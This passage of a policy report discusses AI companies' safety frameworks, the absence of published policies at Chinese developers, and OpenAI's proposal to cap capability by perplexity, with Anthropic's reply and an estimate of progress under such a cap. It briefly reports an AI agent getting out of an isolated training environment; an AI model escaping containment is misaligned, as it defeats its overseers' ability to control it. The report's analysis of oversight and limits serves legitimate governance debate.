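None of the twelve policies in METR's comparison comes from a company in mainland China, and Zhipu AI, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had none in July 2026.

Chinese developers have made broader promises. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a Chinese industry alliance's safety commitments on matters such as safety teams and adversarial testing. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It has "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings, so it is much closer to the Western frameworks than the 2024 commitments are. But it does not bind the companies that build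 China's best-known models.

The gap also affects Western companies' duties. Anthropic's second situation requires strong evidence about every competitor that has a highly capable model or will soon have one. If a Chinese developer reached that point without publishing its safeguards, Anthropic could hardly have such evidence, however careful OpenAI and Google DeepMind were. Many Chinese developers also release their models' weights, and users who download them can remove the safeguards. OpenAI could cite a sufficiently capable model of this kind as a release without comparable safeguards.

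A published framework would give competitors something to check, but outsiders would still have to verify that the company followed it. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including the standard of evidence they demand, to avoid a race to the bottom.

### A common limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called on leading developers to agree on shared safety principles, and the company has since promised to build voluntary standards with them "with or without government support". On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

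*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal in which the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each one. Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind. As an example, it says that in September, after an AI agent got out of an isolated training environment, it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time, "at a real competitive cost".

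OpenAI proposes measuring capability by perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model was about the tokens that came next. If it gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is √(1/16), or 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Better models have lower perplexity, so companies would limit capability by agreeing not to go below a minimum perplexity.

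A number like this leaves much less room for interpretation than a phrase such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which requires evaluators to imagine how a model would help a novice with a basic technical background. Two companies that tested their models on the same text in the same way could compare the results directly, and an auditor with access to the models could repeat the test.

The companies would still have to agree on the method. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16, but the first treats it as one token and the second as two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4. The first model's perplexity per token is 16 and the second's is 4, although they predicted the word equally well. Developers can correct for this by measuring perplexity per character. They would also need a common text, since OpenAI's published figures come from its own code, which its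 competitors cannot use.

Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, the measure that current laws use to decide which models they cover. Better training methods let a company build a stronger model with the same number of operations, so a limit on operations gradually allows more capable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than computing power for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure for limiting progress. Mowshowitz calls it a good candidate for one such measure.

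Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. However, he thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Companies use that later stage, which pretraining loss does not reflect at all, to teach a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

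Companies normally want their models to score well, but under a perplexity limit, a company would benefit if its base model looked worse than it was. It could game the limit by, for example, leaving some material out of pretraining and teaching it to the model later. An auditor who measured only the base model would find that the company had kept to the limit.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining. Ivanov measured open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, with an index that combines many capability tests. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the best models gained 10 points in a year, models under a limit might still gain about 5. Ivanov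 concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

Even a perfect measure could only show precisely when a company had reached a limit. People would still have to judge whether the company could monitor its models well enough to go further, much as OpenAI already judges whether risks are "sufficiently minimized". Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

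The exchange has already changed what the two companies disclose. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, acknowledging that this would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's record, described this as "responding in kind", and said he was eager to work on shared measures. Kaplan states the influence himself, whereas with the frameworks of 2023 it has to be inferred from the timing. The two companies have so far coordinated on disclosure, which is easier than agreeing to hold back a model.
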